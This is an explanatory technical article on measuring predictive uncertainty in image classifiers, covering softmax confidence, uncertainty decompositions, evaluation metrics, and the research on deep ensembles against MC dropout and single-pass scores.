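# Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and single-pass signals as measures of uncertainty in vision models

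## What is predictive uncertainty, and how is an uncertainty score tested?

Predictive uncertainty is the degree of doubt in a single prediction of a statistical model. In computer vision, the prediction is usually a class label for an image, such as "melanoma" for a photograph of skin, and the model is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose parameters are learned from labelled examples. The network returns a label even when the image is blurred, comes from an unfamiliar camera, or shows something that belongs to none of its classes. An uncertainty score is a number, computed alongside the label, that helps a user judge how far to trust that label. With a good score, a hospital can send the doubtful scans to a radiologist and let the software handle the rest.

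The two standard baselines need multiple predictions per image. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that share an architecture and a training set but start from different random seeds. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs one network many times with random units switched off and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. Single-pass methods compute a score from one ordinary run of one network, called a forward pass. Whether single-pass scores work as well as the baselines depends on what they are used for and how success is measured, and researchers have often been careless about both.

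### From an image to a softmax probability

Most of an image classifier consists of layers that turn pixels into a vector of activations, the penultimate features. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, this vector has 2,048 entries. A final linear layer multiplies the feature vector h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, z = Wh + b. The resulting raw scores, one per class, are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

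pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the simplest confidence score because it requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the MSP is 0.67. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the MSP to 0.95. The exponential grows so fast that modest changes in the logits produce large changes in apparent confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as the explanation for confident wrong answers. Softmax also discards information because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities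 as 2, 1 and 0, even though the underlying activations may be very different. Finally, the probabilities must sum to one over the classes the network was trained on, so softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these".

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, its maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 91%. On real test digits that the same classifier got wrong, the MSP averaged 86%. Wrong predictions averaged 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 66% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. These averages are far too high to be read as the probability that a wrong prediction was correct. But wrong predictions also tended to have a lower MSP than correct ones, which is enough for some purposes.

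### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's prediction may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the network's training was insufficient. These are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, and dates its arrival in machine learning to the 2010s.

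Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a model trained to predict fair coin tosses, which can do no better than 50% for each side, however many tosses it sees. In vision, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has the same kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, when the training data have not determined the parameters that matter for a given input. Epistemic uncertainty can fall while aleatoric uncertainty rises. In the coin example of *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the learner does not know at first whether the coin is fair. As tosses accumulate, its epistemic uncertainty disappears and its aleatoric uncertainty rises to the maximum.

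Textbook definitions add that more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. This rule is useful, but it depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample. The input is either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where each label is a coin flip. At input 1, the label is always the same hidden bit, set beforehand by a single coin toss. More data at input 0 would never reveal that bit, but one labelled example at input 1 would. Similarly, more images from one hospital may do little to reduce a network's uncertainty about images from another hospital's scanner.

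To put numbers on the two kinds, most work on ensembles and MC dropout uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely. Suppose M predictors each output a distribution pₘ for the same image, and let p̄ be their average. Then

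H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + MI

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions and represents the aleatoric part. The remainder is the mutual information (MI), which measures disagreement between the predictors and represents the epistemic part. In Bayesian terms, MI is the information about the model's parameters that we expect to gain from learning the image's true label. This gain is small if all plausible versions of the model already agree.

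Two predictors and two classes are enough to see the decomposition at work.

| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top two rows the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. A user who saw only the average could not tell the rows apart. Mutual information distinguishes them because the predictors in the top row agree that both classes are equally likely, while those in the middle row are each nearly certain of different classes. In the bottom row both predictors are confident and agree, so every quantity is low. If both are wrong, the error goes unnoticed. As Smith and Gal point out, mutual information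 can never exceed total entropy, so it must also be low when the averaged prediction is confident.

A single forward pass gives only one distribution, so the mutual information computed from it is zero. The softmax output can show that the classes are nearly tied, but not whether another network trained the same way would disagree. Single-pass methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore have to use another signal, usually the network's features.

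The formula is exact, but reading its terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is an interpretation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention and note that the same variability can count as either type depending on the chosen model and features. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, go further and doubt both that the terms measure these two types of uncertainty and that the total should be their sum. Instead of entropies, some researchers report a cruder measure, the variance of the softmax probabilities across predictors. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why the two measures often behave similarly.

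### Three jobs for an uncertainty score

People ask at least three things of an uncertainty score, and a score can do one of them well and another badly.

Failure detection means ranking a classifier's predictions by confidence so that the wrong ones come last. In practice, this takes the form of selective prediction, where the model abstains on the inputs with the lowest confidence and a person or another system handles them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of all predictions made with 80% confidence should be right.

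Failure detection and OOD detection can require opposite confidence scores for the same image, even though unfamiliar images cause many errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark, illustrates this with a classifier of apes and bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed absent from the training set, its confidence should be high for failure detection but low for an OOD test that labels the new breed an outlier. If it mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, its confidence should be low for failure detection but high for an OOD test, because the image came from the training distribution. The tests agree on other inputs. Confidence should be low under both for a picture of a house number, which belongs to neither class and which the classifier is bound to get wrong. Another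 difficulty with OOD tests is that nobody can say exactly how much blur or change of breed makes an image an outlier.

Selective prediction and OOD detection also differ in their ideal scores, which Paplhám and colleagues compare. For selective prediction, the ideal score is the expected loss of the prediction on that input. This loss includes both aleatoric uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty, which they define as regret (the model's expected loss in excess of the best possible predictor's). An ambiguous image is therefore worth rejecting even if no predictor could do better than the network on it. For OOD detection, the ideal score is the input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution, so it does not depend on the classifier.

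How well a method compares with others can depend on the test. In *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods built on ResNet-50 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods plainly beat it at OOD detection on images from clearly different sources.

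Calibration is also separate from ranking. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives each one a confidence of exactly 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors because every image has the same score. A badly calibrated model can also rank its errors as well as a calibrated one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulated 10,000 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model and from a copy whose confidences were all shifted, which made it badly calibrated. Both models ranked their errors equally well, because a uniform shift does not change the order.

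Which property matters depends on how the score is used. If a doctor reads "90%" on a screen and weighs it against the risk of a biopsy, the score needs to be calibrated, so that about 90% of predictions with that score are correct. If the system only needs a cut-off below which cases go to a doctor, the score doesn't need to be calibrated. Jaeger and colleagues note that one can set such a cut-off on held-out data by finding the threshold that keeps 80% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors. This assumes that later images resemble the held-out ones.

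### Measuring a ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of true detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. For failure detection, the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For OOD detection, the comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar images. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

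Consider ten test images, two of which the classifier gets wrong. Line them up from least to most confident, and suppose the errors fall in first and fourth place:

wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right, right, right

There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair an error with a correct prediction. The error ranked first comes before all eight correct predictions, so eight pairs are in the right order. The error ranked fourth comes before six of them, which adds six more pairs. The AUROC is therefore 14/16 = 0.875.

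Measured by AUROC, MSP performs better than its inflated values suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. It also distinguished noise images from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because although the noise images had an average MSP of 91%, the real digits usually scored higher.

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of errors in the test set, so *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that a higher AUPR may mean either better error detection or a classifier that makes more errors.

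The risk-coverage curve shows what a user gains by abstaining, which AUROC does not measure. It plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, against coverage, the share of inputs the model accepts. In the example, accepting all ten images gives a risk of 2/10. Accepting the seven most confident leaves one error in seven, about 14%, and accepting six leaves none. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve of a CIFAR-100 classifier with MSP as the score. The classifier's error rate was about 29% on all 10,000 test images and about 6% on the more confident half. A perfect ranking would have brought the risk to zero at 71% coverage.

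The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the ten images, the risk is zero when coverage is one to six images, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10 for seven to ten images, which gives an AURC of 0.058. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe AURC as the leading metric for classifiers that can abstain.

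Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the errors must be included as coverage approaches 100%. With both errors at the bottom of the list, the AURC would be 0.031. Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting this minimum to get the excess AURC, or e-AURC, which here is 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.027. They intended to separate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the classifier, but the e-AURC only partly does this. If the scores are pure noise, the expected selective risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage. On a large test set, the e-AURC is then about 0.179 for a classifier with 20% errors and 0.049 for one with 5%, although both rankings are equally worthless. One remedy, which Paplhám and colleagues use, is to divide the e-AURC by the difference in AURC between a random and an ideal ordering, so that an ideal score gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

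AURC also gives heavy weight to errors made with high confidence. If the model's most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when only that image is accepted, and the error counts in every later step of the average. In a set of ten images, an error on the most confident one adds 0.293 to the AURC, while an error on the least confident one adds 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC favoured the entropy score from MC dropout over a method with both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. This result was due to a few highly confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

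Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, accepted or not, before averaging over coverage. The resulting area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) has a direct link to accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The ten images have a = 0.8 and AUROC = 0.875, which gives 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The first term comes from imperfect ranking and the second from having errors at all. When Traub and colleagues rescored thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, the top three changed on five of the six. Small differences in published AURC are therefore a weak reason to prefer one method over another.

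### Measuring the probabilities

The most common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), starts by sorting predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin one takes the gap between accuracy and average MSP, then averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose the five least confident of the ten images have an average MSP of 0.70, and the five most confident have an average of 0.95. Three of the lower five are classified correctly, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.10 on them. All of the upper five are classified correctly, so it is underconfident by 0.05 on those. With these two bins, the ECE is 0.075. If all ten images are placed in one bin, the same classifier has an average confidence of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.80. The ECE falls to 0.025 because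 the opposite gaps partly cancel.

ECE has other problems besides its sensitivity to binning. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, point out that ECE is a biased estimate whose bias can differ between models, and that it measures calibration only for the top class. A model can also get a perfect ECE without distinguishing between images. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 0.1 to every class for every image is right a tenth of the time, so its ECE is zero.

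Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that, on average, a forecaster gets the best score only by reporting the true probabilities. NLL is the average of −ln p over the test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an NLL of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.5. A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an NLL of 0.01 if the first class is correct and 4.6 if the second is, with Brier scores of 0.0002 and 1.96. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate it, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

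Both rules combine accuracy, ranking and calibration in one number. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the score under either rule but not the network's predicted classes. Ashukha and colleagues found that the order of methods by log-likelihood can depend on this constant. They recommend tuning it on held-out data for every method, including ensembles, before comparing them.

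### When the method changes the classifier

An AUROC for failure detection measures how well an uncertainty score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, so these two groups depend on the classifier. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble or of many dropout passes changes some of the predicted labels, and methods that add a term to the training loss may change many more. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that one cannot directly compare different models' AUROCs for failure detection, because each is calculated from different groups of correct and incorrect predictions.

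The ten images show how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose the ranking above comes from an ensemble, and a single network ranks the images in the same order but also gets the second and third ones wrong. The single network's four errors are then on the four images it is least confident about.

| Measure | Ensemble, two errors | Single network, four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
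| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| e-AURC (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0 |
| Risk with eight images accepted | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.080 |

By AUROC and e-AURC, the single network's uncertainty score is perfect and the ensemble's is mediocre. Yet the single network never makes fewer errors than the ensemble at any level of coverage, and it makes more once coverage reaches eight images. The ensemble's AUROC fell because it corrected two mistakes that were easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues argue that, conversely, a method that damages the classifier can get a high AUROC if the errors it adds are easy to detect. They therefore chose AURC as their main metric. AUGRC also measures accuracy and ranking together, but gives less weight to confident errors.

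This problem does not arise when all the scores come from one frozen classifier, because the errors to be detected are then the same. AUROC is therefore a fair way to compare MSP, softmax entropy and a distance in feature space, as long as they are computed on the same trained network and leave its predicted labels unchanged. AUROC is also mostly safe for comparing OOD detection across models, since the familiar and unfamiliar images are the same for every model. But a comparison of how well one network and an ensemble of five detect their own errors should report accuracy alongside AUROC or, better still, the error rate at the coverage the user intends to run.

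## How does a deep ensemble estimate uncertainty?

Engineers had long combined networks to raise accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed using deep ensembles to estimate uncertainty. The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting. Exact Bayesian computation is infeasible for deep networks, and the approximations usually require substantial changes to training. An ensemble only requires running the usual training program several times. Gillis and Trappenberg now call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

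### The recipe

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Set up M networks with the same architecture and different random starting parameters. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order.
4. For a new image, run all M networks and average their probabilities: p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ.

Most image classifiers already meet the condition on the loss, because the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood. Each member can therefore represent aleatoric uncertainty by itself, and the differences between members are supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty.

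The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training. For an image x with label y, the program finds out whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss, and shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixel values between 0 and 255. The network trains on both x and x′ with the same label, which discourages abrupt changes in its probabilities near the training images. Adding x′ improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles less. Later work has mostly left it out.

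Suppose three networks give a skin photograph the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for melanoma, mole and anything else. The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the ensemble predicts melanoma with an MSP of 0.5, although the networks' individual MSPs are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. An ensemble's MSP can never exceed the average MSP of its members, and it is lower than that average when the members' top classes differ. The same outputs give a total entropy of 0.94 nats, an expected entropy of 0.83 and a mutual information of 0.11. A deep ensemble therefore gives several uncertainty scores, which don't all work equally well.

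When the output is a number, such as the distance to a car, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means.

Older ensemble methods often gave each member different data. In bagging, each member gets N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a training set of N. The chance that a given image appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e as N grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct images. Losing the rest makes sense when training always ends at the same solution, because the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks reach different solutions anyway because they start from random weights, and they usually benefit from more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

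### The original experiments

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" first tested image classification with small networks on MNIST and SVHN. Ensembles had a lower classification error, negative log-likelihood and Brier score than MC dropout when both used the same number of predictions per image. The paper did not compare ensembles with dropout on ImageNet because of limited computing power, and varied only the number of Inception networks in the ensemble.

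| Networks | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding a second network gives about half of the error reduction that ten networks achieve, and five networks give 88% of it. Five remains a common choice because of these diminishing returns.

They also tested images from classes absent from the training set. After training networks on MNIST digits, they fed them images of letters from the NotMNIST dataset. As the number of networks grew, the entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster for the ensemble than for MC dropout, which still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Results were similar when networks trained on house numbers were given CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. In an ImageNet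 test, the known classes were dogs and the unknown classes were everything else, and the uncertainty estimates for the unknown classes again improved with more networks.

The last test mixed digits and letters and accepted only predictions above a confidence threshold. MC dropout remained inaccurate even at high thresholds, while the ensemble did much better. The results were persuasive in 2016, but most of the unknown images looked nothing like the training data, and the results were reported as histograms and curves instead of AUROC values. They established ensembles as a strong baseline but did not show why they work.

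### Why averaging lowers the loss

Part of the reason is purely mathematical. The function −ln p is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. If pₘ is the probability that network m gives to the correct class, then

−ln((1/M) Σₘ pₘ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−ln pₘ)

Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with an average of 1.204. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. This is lower than the average loss because averaging the probabilities reduces the second network's loss by more than it increases the first's.

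Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) write this as an identity in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, where the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a gap that grows with their disagreement. For the Brier score, the gap is exactly the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over classes. With two classes, the networks in the example have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble's score is 0.50, which is lower than the average by the summed variance of 0.32.

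The guarantee is only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members, and the better network in the example had a far lower loss than the ensemble. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy, because counting errors is not a convex loss. If three networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong. Ensembles usually improve accuracy, but this depends on the members making different mistakes.

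### Why separate starts give different networks

Training can be pictured as descending a landscape where position represents the network's parameters and height represents its loss. A deep network's landscape has many low regions, often called modes or basins. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated whether networks trained from different random initializations end up in different basins, and whether this changes their predictions.

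Two networks can have different parameters and still compute the same function, so researchers compared predictions as well as parameters, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The final parameter vectors from two random starts were nearly at right angles to each other, and the networks disagreed on many labels despite having similar accuracy. Successive snapshots from one training run were much more alike. A straight line between two separately trained solutions passes through a region of high loss. Curved paths of low loss do connect them, but the predictions change along these paths.

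They then sampled networks near a single solution, using dropout and several kinds of random variation in the parameters. The sampled networks' predictions stayed close to the original's. When the CIFAR-10 networks were given house numbers from SVHN, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement that equals mutual information up to normalization, was 0.384 between independent runs, 0.153 between snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of sampling around one solution. At a given accuracy, independent runs also produced more disagreement than any of the sampling methods, and the difference grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

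A random seed controls both the starting parameters and the order of the images. When Fort and colleagues varied them separately, each made the predictions differ, but the starting parameters mattered more. Runs that share the early part of training can lose much of this variety. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work in which runs that separated only after a certain early point could be joined by a straight line in parameter space without a large rise in loss.

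Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles with loss terms that rewarded or punished disagreement between members. Rewarding it helped ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18, and punishing it was often harmless. Their explanation is that a large network gets most images right with high confidence, so forcing the members to disagree mostly spoils good predictions. They also built over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures gave slight gains, but choosing stronger networks gave much larger gains, even though stronger networks disagreed less. For an ordinary vision model, then, extra variety isn't worth having weaker members.

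### What disagreement between seeds measures

All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same images, so their disagreement can only show how much a prediction depends on the randomness of training. It can't directly show how the prediction would change with a different training set of the same size. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much this omission matters.

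They started from the mutual information between a label and the parameters of a Bayesian model. Under assumptions discussed below, they proved that one can approximate it in large samples by randomly reweighting the training images many times and training on each reweighted set. Let p(D, s) be the prediction of a network trained on reweighted data D with seed s. Write p̄(D) for its average over seeds and p̄ for its average over both. The estimate then splits into two parts:

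- Resampling part: H(p̄) − average over D of H(p̄(D))
- Seed part: average over D of [H(p̄(D)) − average over s of H(p(D, s))]

A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the seed part but is computed once, on the original data. To compare the quantities on CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates trained ten networks on the original images and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. To reduce computation, they used four instead of ten on ImageNet. For a third dataset, with only 900 photographs of skin lesions, they trained small networks on features from an existing ResNet-50.

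| Dataset | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble's mutual information ÷ seed part | Rank correlation with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across test images. The ensemble closely tracked the seed part, which was always the larger of the two. On this account, deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, though they still miss about a third of the total on ImageNet and the skin lesion images.

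Jain and Bates conclude that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than extra data. This is right for the averaged prediction, which depends less on the seeds as networks are added. The uncertainty remaining in a large ensemble's average is therefore mainly the resampling part, which disagreement between seeds doesn't measure.

The theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true label probabilities, and that the data could in principle identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If every suitable network is wrong in the same way, neither part of the estimate will reveal it. For example, if every malignant lesion in a training set was photographed next to a ruler, networks trained from any seed could learn to rely on the ruler, and would then agree that a harmless mole beside a ruler is malignant. Reweighting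 the images wouldn't help, because the ruler would still accompany every malignant lesion. Wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern cause the same problem.

Ensemble members may be more alike than their number suggests when the networks are large. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch (2025) in which nominally independent members behaved like far fewer models, because parts of a large network already act as an ensemble.

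### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one network, so a single network of similar total size might be a fair comparison. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that such a network can reproduce the ensemble's benefits. They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and trained ten more architectures on CIFAR-10 and three more on ImageNet, with five seeds each.

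They first examined the idea that disagreement itself signals unfamiliar images. As a measure of a prediction's uncertainty they took U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which splits in the same way as entropy:

U(p̄) = variance between members + average U of the members

The variance among the members' predictions was higher on shifted images than on ordinary test images. But each member was also less certain on the shifted images, so Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The difference in variance then fell to a few percentage points or became statistically insignificant. The members' disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was shifted beyond what their average uncertainty already provided.

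They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with layers four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, with a correlation between their per-image improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Since the variance between members equals the average gain in Brier score from ensembling, the researchers concluded that this disagreement estimates how much a bigger model would help.

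Their last test measured robustness to shifted images. For single networks, accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, so plotting one against the other puts the networks close to a line. A method that protected especially well against shift would lie above that line. The ensembles fell on it, and the result was the same for NLL and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures.

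In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) compared ensembles with wider single models, using a simplified model called a random-feature regressor. Its hidden layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. When these regressors have more features than training examples, they can fit the training data perfectly, and an infinite ensemble of them makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. In the finite case, averaging M independent models divides their variance by M, and making one model M times wider reduces its variance by roughly the same factor.

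It follows that the variance between members at an input x is

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

where h is a model of finite width and h∞ the infinitely wide one. The variance therefore measures the expected change in the prediction from adding capacity. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, it is also proportional to a standard Bayesian uncertainty, but this fails for more realistic features.

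This is hard to reconcile with Jain and Bates's more favourable account. Their theorem requires large samples and identifiable parameters, whereas Dern and colleagues assume more features than examples, which is closer to how people train image classifiers. But a random-feature regressor doesn't learn its features, and the real networks Dern and colleagues tested were small and used housing data. Neither theory is enough to determine what disagreement between ensemble members means for a modern vision network.

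Abe and colleagues also did not test disagreement on unknown classes. Their shifted images were new, differently sourced or corrupted pictures of the classes the networks had learned. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested unknown classes in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including unused ImageNet classes, textures, medical pictures and noise. Besides the usual scores, they tried the energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is computed from the logits zₖ of one forward pass. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine sets.

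| Score | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Average entropy of the members | – | 0.881 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.835 |
| Energy (averaged for the ensemble) | 0.886 | 0.902 |

Mutual information performed worst, below even the MSP of a single network. Unfamiliar images tended to make every member uncertain, and members that spread their probability over many classes have little room to disagree strongly. The ensemble's entropy did better than a single network's, but the members' average entropy did almost as well, so most of the gain did not come from disagreement.

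Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation. Each network's score is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar images, and different networks miss different images, so averaging the scores cancels some of their errors. This applies the convexity argument to detection instead of classification. If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores, as it did for energy.

One network with the energy score slightly outperformed five networks with entropy, an early sign that the choice of score can matter as much as the number of passes. But on unused ImageNet classes that resembled the training classes, energy from one network reached only 0.760, against 0.782 for its entropy and 0.797 for the ensemble's entropy. Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network is wrongly confident about them. Members can disagree more when each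 is confident, and a single large network cannot measure that disagreement.

The objection therefore weakens the usual explanation of ensembles more than the case for using them. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since it is not always easy to train a single model that matches an ensemble. Anyone with a good training program can run it five times, while a network four times as wide may need retuning. The choice then depends mostly on the available computation.

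### Why cross-validation folds are not a deep ensemble

Many researchers in medical imaging already have five networks left over from cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the training data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four parts, with the remaining part kept for testing. nnU-Net, a widely used program for segmentation (labelling every pixel, or every voxel of a 3D scan), does this by default and averages the five networks' predictions. One can compute an uncertainty score from their disagreement, but the networks differ from a standard deep ensemble because each trains on a different subset of the data.

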